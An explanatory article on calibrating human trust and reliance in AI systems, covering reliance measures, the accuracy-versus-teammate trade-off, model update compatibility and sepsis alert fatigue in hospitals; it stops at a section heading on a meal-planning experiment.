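# Balancing appropriate trust in AI systems against accuracy, efficiency, usability and privacy

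## What does it mean to trust an AI system appropriately?

Appropriate trust in an AI system is trust that matches what the system can do in the case at hand. A person with appropriate trust relies on a chat assistant's answers for tasks it does well and checks or ignores them for other tasks. The subject grew out of research in the 1980s and 1990s on autopilots, plant controls and other automation. It now covers medical decision aids, coding tools, driver assistance, robots, and chat assistants that run on large language models (programs trained on vast amounts of text to produce more of it). Designers can help people judge these systems better by adding a warning, an explanation or a forced pause before the answer appears, but these aids usually require users to give up something else they want, such as time, convenience or privacy.

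People can trust automation too much or too little, and the standard examples of both are older than modern AI. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes pilots who trusted their autopilot and did not take over even as it crashed their Airbus A320. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty let a faulty navigation system take them off course for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. Some paper mill operators had too little trust in automated controllers and refused to use them, so the mills lost much of the benefit.

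### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, which can be a machine, will help a person reach their goals in a situation where the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Someone with no stake in the outcome has no need to trust the agent.

Reliance is the behaviour of acting on a system's output. An observer can see it whether or not the person reports any trust. Its form varies with the system. Relying on a chat assistant may mean pasting its answer into an email. Relying on a car that can steer and brake for itself means, according to *How Can I Trust You?*, switching the system on and watching the road less. Trustworthiness is a property of the system, roughly how well it does the job the person needs done.

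Lee and See use a sequence from social psychology to connect attitude to behaviour. Beliefs about a system shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes behaviour if circumstances allow, which they often don't. An operator may trust the automation and intend to use it, but have no time to engage it or find that doing so isn't worth the effort. Lee and See summarise this by saying that trust guides reliance without completely determining it.

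*A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi et al., 2024) illustrates the gap between belief and behaviour with a driver, Mary, who doubts the accuracy of her new GPS. She uses it anyway on an unfamiliar route because it is better than no guidance. If the GPS is in fact good, her decision to use it matches its quality, but her belief about it does not. When she recognises a landmark halfway there and switches the GPS off, her behaviour no longer matches its quality either.

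Many real users behave like Mary. Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025), on a survey of more than 49,000 software developers, reports that use of AI tools was rising while trust in them fell. According to ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026), 84% used the tools or planned to, while 46% distrusted their accuracy and 33% trusted it. The pattern is similar among the general public. Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (2025) covers over 48,000 people in 47 countries. The New Times' *Global study reveals trust of AI remains critical challenge* reports that 66% of them used AI regularly but only 46% were willing to trust it, and 66% said they relied on its output without evaluating accuracy. These answers are about AI in general, from people using the tools of 2025. A developer could generally distrust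 AI code and still be right to accept a particular ten lines of it. The surveys therefore show that more people use AI than trust it, but not how much of that use is a mistake.

Interviews suggest one reason why people's trust in AI can diverge from their use of it. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (Pal, Duddu and colleagues, 2026) reports in-depth interviews with eight graduate students in computer science. The students trusted their teaching assistants but avoided asking them questions for fear of looking incompetent. They thought AI was unreliable but used it constantly, because it was always available and nobody would judge them. "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option," one said. The sample is too small to show how common this is. But if the pattern holds more widely, making an assistant more accurate or more candid could change what people think of it without changing how they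 use it.

Experiments that record both attitude and behaviour find at most a moderate link between them. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's scores on a trust questionnaire correlated at 0.425 with how often they followed the AI's advice, so the scores accounted for about 18% of the variation. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) separates several dimensions of trust and finds that only trust in the assistant's competence predicted reliance, with a standardised coefficient of just 0.209.

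People can also rely on an AI system regardless of whether it is trustworthy, which is more worrying. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people answer 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discuss five of them with an AI assistant for up to five minutes each. The experimenters instructed some assistants to always argue for the right answer and others to always argue for the wrong one. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, assistants with a good record persuaded them 67% of the time and assistants with a bad record 21%. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% for the good record and 48% for the bad one, and Jones and colleagues treat the two as equally persuasive. They call the outcome trust, but they measured whether people adopted the advice, which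 is reliance. They had chosen questions that people find hard, and students in a preliminary test got 47% right, close to chance. People might well have caught the bad assistant without feedback on easier questions, but they most want help with hard ones.

### What trust rests on

People need a basis for their trust if it is to match the system, and Lee and See sort the possible bases into three kinds. *Performance* is what the automation does, including its reliability and its record at the operator's task. *Process* is how it works and whether its methods suit the situation. *Purpose* is why its designers built it and whether the current use is one they intended. A driver might trust lane-keeping because it has held the lane for a year (performance), because she understands that it follows the painted lines (process), or because the manufacturer designed it for motorways and she is on one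 (purpose).

People infer one basis for trust from another. A good record suggests a sound method, and a known purpose suggests what the method will be. Trust with several bases tends to be sturdy, but trust based only on the record can collapse after one failure. The driver who knows that the system relies on painted lines also has a reason to take over on a road without any, which the record can't give her.

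Lee and See divide the match between trust and capability into three parts. *Calibration* is whether the level of trust corresponds to the level of capability; they call too much trust overtrust and too little distrust. *Resolution* is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. It is poor when a large drop in what the system can do produces only a slight drop in trust. *Specificity* is whether trust attaches to particular functions and moments or to the system as a whole. Specificity matters a good deal for chat assistants because the same program may summarise a contract well and then invent a court case. A user whose trust is about right on average will trust the invented case too much and the summary too little.

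Researchers still don't agree on what "appropriate trust" means. Mehrotra and colleagues screened 1,697 articles published between 2012 and mid-2022, kept 65, and found overlapping terms: "calibrated trust" in 16 articles, "appropriate reliance" in 8, and "warranted trust" in 6. They propose that trust is appropriate when a person's belief about a system's trustworthiness matches its actual trustworthiness. *Calibrated* trust reaches this match through correction over repeated use, while *warranted* trust is caused by the system's trustworthiness rather than by something else, such as a polished design.

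One definition that Mehrotra and colleagues collected equates appropriate trust with the share of tasks on which people used the model's prediction when it was right and did not use it when it was wrong. By that definition, Mary trusts her GPS appropriately for the first half of the drive, whereas by Mehrotra and colleagues' own definition she never does. A designer who cares about Mary's belief has a reason to show her the GPS's record, while a designer who looks only at her behaviour sees no problem until the landmark. Using "trust" for the attitude and "reliance" for the behaviour, as Lee and See do, lets designers specify which one they mean.

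### Measuring appropriate reliance

Appropriate reliance means accepting an AI system's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Overreliance is accepting wrong output, and underreliance is rejecting right output. Researchers have measured these in ways that give conflicting results for the same person.

The oldest way to measure trust is to ask people about it. *Effects of reliability indicators on usage, acceptance and preference* describes a common questionnaire by the psychologist Moritz Körber, which follows Lee and See's three bases of trust. It has items on the system's competence and reliability, on whether the system is understandable and predictable, and on the developers' intentions. Nearly 40% of the articles in Mehrotra and colleagues' review rely on self-reports, about 26% on behaviour and nearly 20% on both. Questionnaires measure the attitude of trust more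 directly than behaviour does, but nobody knows which score on a seven-point scale is right for a system that is correct 80% of the time. Some experimenters therefore change the system's reliability, in one case from 100% down to 67%, 50% and finally 0%, and check whether the ratings follow. This tests whether trust moves in the right direction, but the ratings could still be too high throughout.

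Behavioural measures of trust start from whether people accept the system's suggestions. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (Figliè, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) lists three tests used to judge whether acceptance is excessive. The first is whether people accept suggestions more often than the system is right. The second is whether they accept wrong suggestions at a higher rate than right ones. The third, and most demanding, compares how often they accept wrong suggestions when they would have been right unaided with how often they accept right suggestions when they would have been wrong unaided.

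An example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose an AI answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. Ann accepts every answer. Ben accepts 80 answers at random and works out the other 20 himself. Cleo reads each answer and decides whether to accept it. She accepts 72 of the 80 right answers and 8 of the 20 wrong ones, and corrects the other 12 wrong ones. She rejects the other 8 right answers but still reaches the correct answer on 4 of them.

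| | Answers accepted | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | Correct at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 100 | 80 | 20 | 80 |
| Ben (on average) | 80 | 64 | 16 | 64, plus those he gets right alone among the other 20 |
| Cleo | 80 | 72 | 8 | 72 + 12 + 4 = 88 |

If we judge reliance by comparing acceptance rate with accuracy, Ann relies too much, while Ben and Cleo are both perfect because each accepts 80% of the answers from a system that is right 80% of the time. Yet Ben accepted 16 wrong answers, and to beat Ann's total he would have to get more than 16 of the 20 he rejected right unaided, which would require him to be more accurate than the AI. For most people who want an AI's help, Ben's policy is worse than Ann's, even though it scores better on this measure.

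Ben also passes the second test on the list, which compares how often people accept wrong and right answers. He accepts 80% of each and Ann accepts 100% of each, and people fail the test only if they do worse than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. Cleo differs from both, but this is visible only when her two rates are compared. She accepts 90% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones, so her overreliance is 8 in 20 and her underreliance is 8 in 80.

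Even those two rates don't measure error recovery, which means replacing a wrong answer with a right one. Cleo rejected 12 wrong answers and corrected all of them. If she had replaced them with 12 other wrong answers, her acceptance rates would be the same, but she would finish with 76, below Ann. Spotting an error is only useful to someone who can fix it, or who can at least stop and ask.

The best recent survey of these measures is by Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*. They began with 729 search results and ended with 22 experiments that measure appropriate reliance objectively. Ten follow what they call the traditional view, which counts wrong advice followed and right advice refused. Another ten use a pair of measures that Max Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023. These need the person to answer once before seeing the advice and once after:

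- *Relative AI reliance*: of the cases where the person began wrong and the AI was right, the share in which the person switched to the AI's answer.
- *Relative self-reliance*: of the cases where the person began right and the AI was wrong, the share in which the person held firm.

The remaining two experiments ask whether the technology's influence on the person did good or harm.

Schemmer's two measures exclude every case in which the person and the AI agreed from the start. This is reasonable because agreement doesn't show who relied on whom, but it leaves out cases where both were wrong and the AI's answer may have made the person more sure of the mistake. The measures also require the person's first answer, which people outside a laboratory seldom write down.

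The most common measure in the 22 experiments is the accuracy of the final decision, used in 16. Thirteen report overreliance and only 8 report underreliance, so there is less evidence on how often people reject good advice. Eight measure how often people agree with the AI, and eight how often they switch to its answer, but neither measure accounts for whether the AI was right. Raees and Papangelis argue that trust ratings are no substitute, because people may express high trust in a system merely because it agrees with them. Definitions also vary. In the body of their review, overreliance means accepting wrong advice, while the formula in the appendix counts only cases where the advice changed a correct first answer to a wrong one. Figures for "overreliance" from two studies may therefore not be comparable. Most of the evidence also comes from people with no special stake in the task, since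 20 of the 22 experiments used novices, mainly crowd workers.

All of this assumes that an answer is right or wrong and that a person either accepts or rejects it, but a developer using a coding assistant may ask for a plan, reject half of it, paste in one function and rewrite another. For such work, Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Offloading Score*, estimate the fraction of steps the tool saved. The score is (*m* − *n*)/*m*, where *n* is the number of steps taken with the tool and *m* is the estimated number without it. They gave 40 developers either one hour or four to build a web application, expecting time pressure to increase reliance. The score averaged 0.451 in the short condition and 0.308 in the long one, a statistically significant difference. An older measure, the fraction of AI-written code that developers kept, was also higher in the short condition (0.152 versus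 0.052), but that difference was not statistically significant. With only 20 people in each group, this is weak evidence that the older measure misses changes in reliance.

Developers who offloaded more generally understood their finished program less well, but some offloaded a lot and understood it thoroughly because they had used the tool to learn. A high offloading score is therefore not a fault in itself. Whether reliance is appropriate depends here on what the developer wanted from it, and counting steps can't measure that.

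### The goals that compete

People usually want several things from an AI system besides well-placed trust. *Accuracy* is how often the system's answers, or the decisions people make with its help, are right. *Efficiency* is how little time, effort and money a result takes. *Usability* is how easily people can learn and operate the system, and how content they are to keep using it. *Privacy* is how much control people have over who learns what about them.

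Some improvements serve several of these goals at once, as when a new model is both faster and more often right, but a gain in one may not improve the others. In Figliè and colleagues' experiment with 134 industrial decision-makers, a chat interface felt less demanding than a dashboard and was quicker on the simpler tasks, but it did not consistently improve accuracy. Once the easy improvements are gone, the goals compete for limited resources, including the user's attention and information about the user. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) reports from earlier experiments that interfaces that force people to think first may reduce overreliance but take more effort to use. Feedback allowed Jones and colleagues' participants to tell good assistants from bad, but to give people feedback on real decisions, someone has to keep a record of what they asked and how it turned out.

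Cleo's approach also has a drawback. She can't know in advance which 20 answers are wrong, so she has to read all 100. At a minute each, she spends 100 minutes to get 8 more answers right than Ann, or 12.5 minutes for each extra correct answer. That is worth the time if the answers are drug doses, but not if they are captions for holiday photographs.

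## Is the most accurate system the best one to rely on?

If the AI gave a believable confidence level for each of its 100 answers, Cleo could accept the high-confidence ones without checking them and work out only the doubtful ones herself. The amount of work this saved her would depend on how many answers she could accept unchecked, and an AI with lower overall accuracy may give her more of those.

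### When it pays to accept an answer

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020) model this choice in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* A person receives a recommendation with confidence *p* and either accepts it unchecked or ignores it and solves the task alone. A right decision earns 1 point and a wrong one loses β points, where β is at least 1. Accepting takes no effort, while solving the task takes effort that subtracts λ points. A person who solves the task is right with probability *a*, which is the same for every task.

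If *p* is accurate, accepting earns 1 with probability *p* and loses β otherwise. The expected payoff is *p* − (1 − *p*)β, or (1 + β)*p* − β. By the same reasoning, solving has an expected payoff of (1 + β)*a* − β − λ. The −β appears on both sides and cancels, so accepting is at least as good when (1 + β)*p* ≥ (1 + β)*a* − λ. Dividing by 1 + β gives the acceptance threshold:

*p* ≥ *a* − λ/(1 + β)

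| Person's accuracy *a* | Cost of a mistake β | Cost of solving λ | Accept when confidence is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.95 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.2 | 0.88 |

Even a person who never makes mistakes should accept an AI's answer that is 75% likely to be right if the effort of solving the task herself would offset half the value of a right answer. If solving it would take little effort, she should accept only an answer that is at least 95% likely to be right. Anything that makes answers easier to check, as some explanations do, therefore raises how confident she should be before accepting one unchecked.

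Higher stakes raise the threshold less than one might expect. Raising the penalty for a mistake from 1 to 9 moves it only from 0.80 to 0.88, because saving effort matters less when mistakes are more serious. No penalty can push it past 0.90, the person's own accuracy. Even if lives depend on the answer, someone who is right 90% of the time gains nothing by overruling one that is 95% likely to be right.

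### Why a less accurate model can be the better partner

In this model the AI's accuracy matters only on the answers the person accepts, because she ignores the rest. A simple classifier will inevitably get some answers wrong. Developers usually train classifiers with a measure called log-loss, which penalises errors whether or not the person would accept the answer.

Two hypothetical models each give 100 answers to a person who is always right when she solves a task herself (*a* = 1, β = 1, λ = 0.5). She accepts an answer when the model's confidence is at least 75%.

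| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers at 95% confidence | 40 | 60 |
| Remaining answers | 60 at 70% | 40 at 50% |
| Right answers from the AI alone | 80 | 77 |
| Tasks the person solves | 60 | 40 |
| Right decisions at the end | 98 | 97 |
| Total payoff | 98 − 2 − 30 = 66 | 97 − 3 − 20 = 74 |

Model B is less accurate than Model A on its own, and a person working with it makes slightly worse final decisions. It is still the better teammate here because the person solves 20 fewer tasks. An AI can help a person who never makes mistakes only by saving her effort, so "best teammate" here means the AI with the best trade-off between work saved and mistakes added. A hospital that cared only about correct decisions would prefer Model A.

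Bansal and colleagues trained classifiers directly on the pair's expected payoff, using the same values of *a*, β and λ. They used two artificial datasets and four real ones, of which two covered credit risk, one re-arrest and one deaths in hospital. On an artificial dataset built to show the effect, a linear classifier's accuracy fell from 0.858 to 0.693, while expected utility rose from 0.524. The size of the rise is uncertain, because it is 0.102 according to the paper's results table but 0.082 according to its text.

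On all four real datasets, however, realised utility (the payoff a simulated person gets by following the acceptance rule) fell for both the linear classifier and a small neural network. For hospital deaths, the linear classifier's expected utility rose by 0.066, but its realised utility fell from 0.800 to 0.765.

Bansal and colleagues describe this as a familiar problem in machine learning, a mismatch between the quantity a model trains on and the one its users want. Some of the mismatch comes from their formula, which scores each accepted answer by the confidence the AI placed on the truth. Suppose an AI is 80% confident, is right 80% of the time, and β is 1. The formula gives it 0.6 when it is right and −0.6 when it is wrong, an average of 0.36, though the actual payoffs average 0.6. If the same AI claimed 100% confidence and was still right 80% of the time, the formula's average would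 rise to 0.6, though its decisions would be no better. The formula therefore rewards overstated confidence on accepted answers, although Bansal and colleagues present expected utility as a measure that rewards calibrated confidence.

This also weakens Bansal and colleagues' warning that the most accurate linear classifiers for one credit dataset and for re-arrest, though right 73% and 67% of the time, made the person and classifier together do worse than the person alone. They based this on expected utilities of 0.487 and 0.485, which are below the 0.5 a person gets by solving everything alone. But the realised utilities were 0.575 and 0.520, so the simulated person did gain from the classifiers. Retraining lowered both realised utilities to 0.5. On the credit data, it did so by making the classifier uncertain about everything, which left the person to do all the work.

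A less accurate model can be more useful to the people who work with it. Bansal and colleagues reduced each real dataset to two features and searched exhaustively for the linear classifier with the highest realised utility. On new cases, its utility was higher than the most accurate classifier's by 0.005 for hospital deaths and 0.007 for re-arrest, but slightly lower on both credit datasets. These experiments give little reason to expect a large gain on real data from choosing a model for its utility rather than its accuracy.

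### Do people follow the rule?

The people in those experiments were simulated. They knew their own accuracy, believed the AI's stated confidence, and never checked an answer when that confidence was above the threshold. Bansal and colleagues call skipping this check dangerous in real settings, because a previously reliable model can fail when conditions change.

The harm from poor calibration grows with the stakes. Suppose the AI attaches 90% confidence to answers that are right 70% of the time. In the first row of the threshold table, a person who accepts them earns 0.4 per task instead of the 0.5 she would earn by solving the tasks herself. In the last row, she loses 2.0 per task instead of 0.2.

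Confidence can also be calibrated without helping anyone decide which answers to check. An AI that reports 80% confidence in every answer and is right 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but Cleo could only accept everything or check everything. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) makes the point formally. For delegation to work, whoever assigns the tasks must be calibrated finely enough to identify where the person predicts better and where the model does.

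People do seem to broadly follow the rule that those who are more likely to be right should demand more from the AI. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) examines 206 trials in which 27 participants first gave an answer that differed from the AI's. They switched to the AI's answer 81.8% of the time when they were least confident and 35.9% when they were most confident. But the link between confidence and switching held after controlling for whether the participant and the AI were right, so people were responding to how sure they felt as well as to how right they were. The sample is small, and the researchers looked for this pattern only after collecting the data.

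Self-confidence is a poor estimate of *a* if people overrate themselves. Someone who believes she is right 90% of the time but is right only 70% of the time will use a threshold of 0.80 when the correct one is 0.60 (with β = 1 and λ = 0.2), and will redo a lot of work that the AI does better. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), a study of advice from a language model, participants were more confident in themselves than in the model under every condition. The gap was widest when the interface showed no uncertainty (4.28 for themselves against 3.24 for the model) and narrowest when it marked uncertainty on individual relations in the model's reasoning (4.09 against 3.52). These ratings show that an interface can change how people compare themselves with the model, but they don't show that the participants were wrong to trust themselves more.

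*Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026) proves that people can learn the best policy more efficiently when the AI's confidence lines up perfectly with their own. This alignment helps them learn when to rely on the AI, but the person and the AI must also make different mistakes if the pair is to do better than either alone. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) found that only about 30% of 4,000 pairings of people and image classifiers did better than both of their members.

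When a person and an AI together perform worse than they could, the person may be following the AI too often, too rarely, or on the wrong questions. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gives a way to separate these failures. It defines reliance as how often a person chooses the AI's answer when it differs from their own.

Suppose Dana and an AI disagree on 100 yes-or-no questions, so exactly one of them is right each time. The AI is right on 90% of the 50 questions about arithmetic and 20% of the 50 about local customs. Always following the AI gives 55 right answers, and always following Dana gives 45. Guo and colleagues call the better result, 55, the *rational baseline*. Following the AI on arithmetic and Dana on customs gives 85, the *rational benchmark*, so by combining what they know, the pair can get up to 30 more right answers than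 the baseline.

Dana follows the AI on 60 questions, 35 about arithmetic and 25 about customs, and gets 58 right. Anyone who followed the AI 60 times could get at most 79 right, by following it on all the arithmetic questions and 10 of the customs questions. Of the 30 answers available, Dana loses 6 by following the AI too often, a *reliance loss* of 0.2. She loses another 21 by following it on the wrong questions, a *discrimination loss* of 0.7. A general warning that the AI makes mistakes might lead her to follow it on 50 questions instead of 60, but she still wouldn't know which 50 to choose.

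Guo and colleagues reanalysed three published experiments this way. In one, led by Bansal, people answered law school admission questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Together they did better than either the person or the AI alone. Bansal's team suspected that explanations had not improved results further because they made people rely on the AI too much. The reanalysis found that people did rely on it too much, but that this lowered their accuracy very little. Most of the loss came from misjudging which of the AI's answers to accept.

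In another experiment, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine with help from an AI. The AI was so much better at this than they were that even a perfect decision-maker would have gained little from also considering their judgments, so we can't learn much from this experiment about how well people and AI work together. In the last experiment, on predicting re-arrest, people who gave their own estimate before seeing the AI's had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss.

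The size of the discrimination loss depends on what a perfect decision-maker could have known. If every question is unique, the benchmark calculated from the data uses hindsight about who was right, so some of Dana's "loss" would be unavoidable bad luck. Guo and colleagues repeated the analysis with similar cases grouped together, which removes much of this hindsight, and reached the same conclusions. Like Schemmer's measures, their framework requires the person's own first answer, and it covers only choices between that answer and the AI's.

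### What an update does to experienced users

When an AI's stated confidence is missing or unreliable, people learn from experience which questions it gets wrong. An update can make that knowledge false. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical doctor whose AI predicts with 95% accuracy which patients will return to hospital. After a year, she has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate but makes its errors on the elderly. Although the new version is more accurate overall, the doctor now accepts bad advice about elderly patients because she still trusts the AI on them.

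They tested this with paid online workers in a game. An AI called Marvin labelled objects as defective or not, and the worker either accepted the label or paid for a perfect answer. Accepting a right label earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one lost 16, and the perfect answer earned nothing, so accepting was profitable on average only when the label was more than 80% likely to be right. Marvin was right 80% of the time, so accepting every label also earned nothing on average. To make money, workers had to learn from feedback where Marvin erred, for instance on blue squares.

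Halfway through the 150 rounds, Marvin's accuracy rose to 85%. For some workers, the new errors were a subset of the old ones, such as only small blue squares, and their earnings improved. For others, Marvin began to mislabel objects it used to get right. These workers earned less than they would have with the old Marvin, because they had learned when to trust it and kept accepting those labels out of habit, losing 16 cents whenever one was wrong. By contrast, someone who had learned nothing and accepted every label would have begun to earn a cent a round.

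The game gave feedback after every decision, which let workers eventually relearn the pattern. Few real users get such feedback, and participants in Jones and colleagues' study couldn't tell good assistants from bad ones without it.

Bansal and colleagues measure an update's *compatibility* as the share of cases the old model got right that the new one also gets right. They trained classifiers on 200 examples and then retrained them on 5,000. One model that predicts hospital deaths improved from 0.68 to 0.77 in area under the curve (AUC), which measures how well a model ranks patients who will die above those who won't. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The update's compatibility was 0.40, so the new model got wrong 60% of the cases that the old one had got right. Such a large increase in training data is a much bigger change than most updates. Compatibility for the other datasets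 and models was between 0.53 and 0.76.

Their remedy is to add a penalty to the training loss, giving *L*<sub>c</sub> = *L* + λ<sub>c</sub>*D*, where *L* is the ordinary loss and *D* is the same loss counted only on cases the old model got right. (λ<sub>c</sub> is a weight the developer chooses and is unrelated to the cost of solving a task.) Raising λ<sub>c</sub> increases the penalty for new errors relative to old ones. At first this improves compatibility while barely reducing accuracy, but pushing compatibility close to 1 can reduce accuracy considerably. Developers could instead retrain users after each update, but frequent updates would take up much of the users' time, and the changes are often impossible to summarise.

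A high compatibility score doesn't guarantee that a particular user is safe. In the readmission example, the new version is wrong about only 2 patients in 100. Even if the old version had been right about both, the score would be 93/95, or about 0.98. But if 10 of those 100 patients are elderly and both errors are among them, the doctor's trust is now misplaced for one elderly patient in five.

Martinez, Gal and colleagues (2020) address this in *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* by giving extra weight in training to the kinds of cases a particular user handles. The trade-off between compatibility and accuracy improved by around 20% on average and by more than 300% for one user. In that user's dataset, though, 3 of the 10 users ended up slightly worse off. All 10 were students whose answers the model was predicting, so the test shows that the method changes the model but not that anyone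 relies on it more wisely.

### False alarms and misses

Hospital software scores patients for their risk of an illness and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold. The designer or the hospital chooses this threshold in advance for everyone. Lowering it catches more ill patients but also causes more false alarms.

If 10 of 1,000 patients are ill, an alert with 90% sensitivity flags 9 of them. If its specificity is also 90%, it correctly ignores 891 of the 990 healthy patients but flags the other 99. Staff get 108 alarms, of which 9 (about 8%) are true, so they make 12 checks for each ill patient they find. This is worthwhile if a check takes two minutes and the illness is deadly, provided that staff respond to later alarms as carefully as they did to the first.

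*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) analysed more than a million reminders to 112 primary care clinicians. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder per patient visit, and 10% less likely for each five-point rise in the percentage of reminders that were repeats for the same patient. Newly introduced reminders did not lose their effect over the months, which suggests that the cause was too much uninformative material at once rather than boredom with a familiar message. The study did not assign clinicians different numbers of reminders, so other differences between them may explain part of the result.

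The best-documented case from a deployed system is an alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat within hours. Epic Systems, which makes hospital record software, released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Researchers at the University of Michigan tested it on nearly 40,000 hospital stays. Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* gives its AUC as 0.63, against the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. The model flagged nearly one patient in five, and 12% of those it flagged had sepsis. It also missed two-thirds of patients with sepsis, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Epic replied that each health system has to set its own threshold to balance false negatives against false positives.

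A threshold can also stop working when the patients change. EHRIntelligence reports that the University of Michigan switched off its alerts in April 2020 after nurses complained that there were too many. Across 24 hospitals, the share of patients who triggered an alert each day rose from 9% to 21% around the arrival of COVID-19.

Epic replaced the model in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems. It performed better than the old one at every site, with an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92. At a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the old version. Staff would still have to handle 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case that began within the next 12 hours. The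 threshold that caught 60% of cases ranged from a score of 14 at one site to 37 at another, so a hospital can't simply copy the threshold another hospital uses.

Across the sites, the model ranked patients best at MetroHealth in Cleveland (AUC 0.92), but only 20% of the patients it flagged there had sepsis. At Oregon Health & Science University, its AUC was 0.85 and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. Sepsis was more than three times as common among the Oregon patients, so there were more true cases for the alert to find. A nurse in Oregon therefore had better reason to believe an alert, even though the model was less accurate there.

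Counting each patient only once also makes alerts look more reliable than they seem on the ward. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, ran the new model silently on 31,951 hospital stays in the Boston area, without adapting it to local patients. They found 6 false alerts for every true one when they counted each patient once, but 24 when they counted every prediction. Many hospitals mute an alert for some hours after it fires. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated eight hours of muting, the AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.53, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. They think early false alerts cause the system to be muted just before patients fall ill.

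Recent evidence on behaviour agrees with the older findings. Mirugwe (2026) reports in *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023. AgileMD's *Sepsis Alliance Webinar Recap* identifies the system as Yale's and reports over 140,000 alerts in ten months. However, AgileMD promotes a rival tool, and staff who didn't click on an alert may still have attended to the patient.

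*Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviews 48 studies of alerts from wearable monitors, of which 30 found mainly negative effects. Staff in some hospitals ignored alarms or turned them off. One clinician interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* felt no fatigue because the alerts were so poor that nobody relied on them. In *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, however, one clinician said that false positives are tolerable for more serious conditions, though another could not recall the sepsis flag ever leading them to a new case.

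Staff responded much more often to TREWS, a sepsis alert developed at Johns Hopkins. Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* reports that staff evaluated almost 90% of its alerts and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those. In the example of 1,000 patients, if staff respond to a random 13% of the 108 alarms, they find about one of the 10 ill patients. A stricter setting might catch only 6 of the 10 but raise just 10 false alarms, so that 6 of its 16 alarms are true. If staff respond to 90% of those 16 alarms, they find about five ill patients, more than with the setting that detects more cases. However, the response rates come from different hospitals and tools. Mirugwe notes that TREWS also differed in its training data, its institutional support and clinicians' role in its design, so precision alone may not explain why staff paid more attention to it.

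Showing that alerts save lives is harder. When staff confirmed a TREWS alert within three hours, the patient had an 18.7% lower risk of dying in hospital. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* rates that study at serious risk of bias, because staff may respond fastest when patients are obviously ill or when a shift has enough nurses. There is randomised evidence on speed of treatment. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* describes a trial in Thailand in which 68% of sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour when doctors had an alert, compared with about 60% under usual care.

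Some hospitals avoid ignored alarms by letting software respond first. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality* (Xi, 2026) summarises a study of an alert that automatically called the hospital's emergency team when a patient seemed to be deteriorating. The team received more calls, and fewer patients died.

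## What does it cost to make people think before they accept an answer?

A *cognitive forcing function* is a step in an interface that makes people reason about a decision before they act on advice. It requires more effort from staff than automation does, such as hospital software that calls the emergency team by itself. The idea comes from medicine, where doctors use checklists, take a "diagnostic time-out" or explicitly rule out an alternative before settling on a diagnosis. With an AI system, users may have to answer before seeing the advice, wait for it, or ask for it. These steps all add friction, but friction doesn't always make people think, since someone can click through a "Confirm" button or an approval prompt in a coding agent without reasoning.

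In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) base their case for forcing on psychology's distinction between fast, habitual thinking and slow, deliberate thinking. Studying explanations is tiring, so people form a general impression of how good the AI is and follow or ignore its advice accordingly. The mere presence of an explanation can improve that impression. Designers who attach an explanation to each piece of advice assume that people will study it, but if this account is right, better explanations won't help much until something makes people read them.

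### The meal-planning experiment

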